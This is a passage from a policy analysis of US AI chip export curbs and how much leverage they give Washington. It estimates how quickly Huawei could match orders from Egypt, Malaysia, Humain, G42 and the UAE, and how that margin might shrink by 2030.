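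Brazil's government began by assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports, Jornal de Brasília reported in *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, Queiroz (2026) notes that the rule could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer, as well as private data centers, though it is not an embargo. In the column *Data center no Brasil*, Souza connects American interest in Brazil to ByteDance's data center in the state of Ceará. Brazil wants to sell computing power to foreign customers, so checks on who those customers are would directly affect its plans.

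These reactions suggest that Washington can demand anti-diversion terms without losing the buyer. But they are only three weeks of public statements, and a government that was talking to Huawei would have good reason to keep quiet. A threat to switch to Huawei would also have had little credibility, because the 910C was sold out in China and the 950DT was scarce.

Strict enforcement of US chip curbs could weaken American leverage later. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of Southeast Asian data center capacity at roughly 32 to 63 percent. The range is wide, probably because "linked" could mean an owner, a tenant or an investor. Even at the low end, the region could lose a large part of its data center business. Huawei couldn't replace the lost Nvidia chips soon, but governments that have lost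 Chinese tenants may be less willing to accept the next American demand.

### Where the leverage is strong and where it is weak

The table shows how long Huawei would take to match the computing power of each order if it devoted 5 percent of its 2026 output to that buyer alone.

| Order | Time needed | US leverage from chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt's government system | 8 days | Weak |
| Malaysia's AI cloud, if the whole budget bought 910Cs | 5 months | Moderate |
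| Humain's program with Nvidia | 2.4 years | Strong |
| G42's first license | 5.5 years | Strong |
| One year of the reported UAE deal | 44 years | Very strong |

The difference is larger for training models. DeepSeek struggled to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips even with help from the company's engineers, but a government that only wants to run a finished Chinese model can use the chips fairly easily.

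Fear of American legal reach weakens US leverage even for fairly large orders. If a government thinks an American court could demand its files, faster chips don't make up for that risk. Washington can respond by letting local companies own and run Nvidia's chips. Huang has promoted this for years as "sovereign AI", and YTL's project in Malaysia is an example.

The November rule makes that answer less convincing because it exempts American companies, but not local operators, from the country license requirement. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) notes that this could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand. The exemption also steers governments toward the suppliers that worry them most. Faster licensing for locally owned data centers that serve only local customers would reduce the problem, with little added risk of diversion.

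Washington can use other kinds of leverage where chips give it little. Egypt has long received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, so it has reasons to avoid a quarrel over 2,000 chips whether or not Huawei can deliver them. Rubio's call to Anwar also applied pressure that did not depend on withholding chips. Such pressure may work, but each use uses up goodwill that Washington might want for something more important than a small government data center.

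### How long the advantage could last

If Huawei keeps exporting at most 5 percent of its output, it will be unable to fill the large orders for years. Using only Chinese HBM, it could export 50,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, and at that rate supplying Humain's program would still take two years. In the higher case for 2028, Huawei would produce twice as much, and supplying the program would take one year.

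If Chinese memory production grew very fast, as in one Epoch AI scenario, Washington would lose much of its leverage over mid-sized buyers by 2030 but keep it over the largest. Five percent of Huawei's output would then be 600,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough to match Humain's program in six to nine weeks and G42's first license in three to five months. A yearly order of 500,000 chips would still be too large. If those chips were Nvidia's Rubin Ultras, Huawei would need five to eight years at that rate to match a single year's order.

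Demand inside China could delay even that, since Eric Xu expects the chip shortage there to last beyond 2029. Beijing could divert chips from Chinese buyers to supply a few foreign governments, but it could hardly do so for dozens.

Washington could also lose leverage sooner through its own decisions. McGuire warned that selling China millions of H200s would let China offer subsidized data centers abroad, using either those chips or the Ascends they replaced at home. Nvidia has stopped those shipments, but the policy that allowed them is still in place. US allies Japan and the Netherlands could also speed that loss if they let their companies sell SMIC and CXMT the equipment to expand faster.

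Competition among American suppliers is much less of a threat to US leverage. AMD, Google and Amazon also design accelerators, but the export rules cover their chips too. A buyer that switches from Nvidia to AMD may get a lower price but still needs the same license. These companies' output adds to American leverage. On McGuire's rough assumptions, Google's accelerators in 2025 had about a third of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and nearly seven times that of Huawei's, even using his high estimate for Huawei. If Washington grants the licenses, buyers tired of waiting for Nvidia's halted shipments could find another American supplier more easily than a Chinese one.
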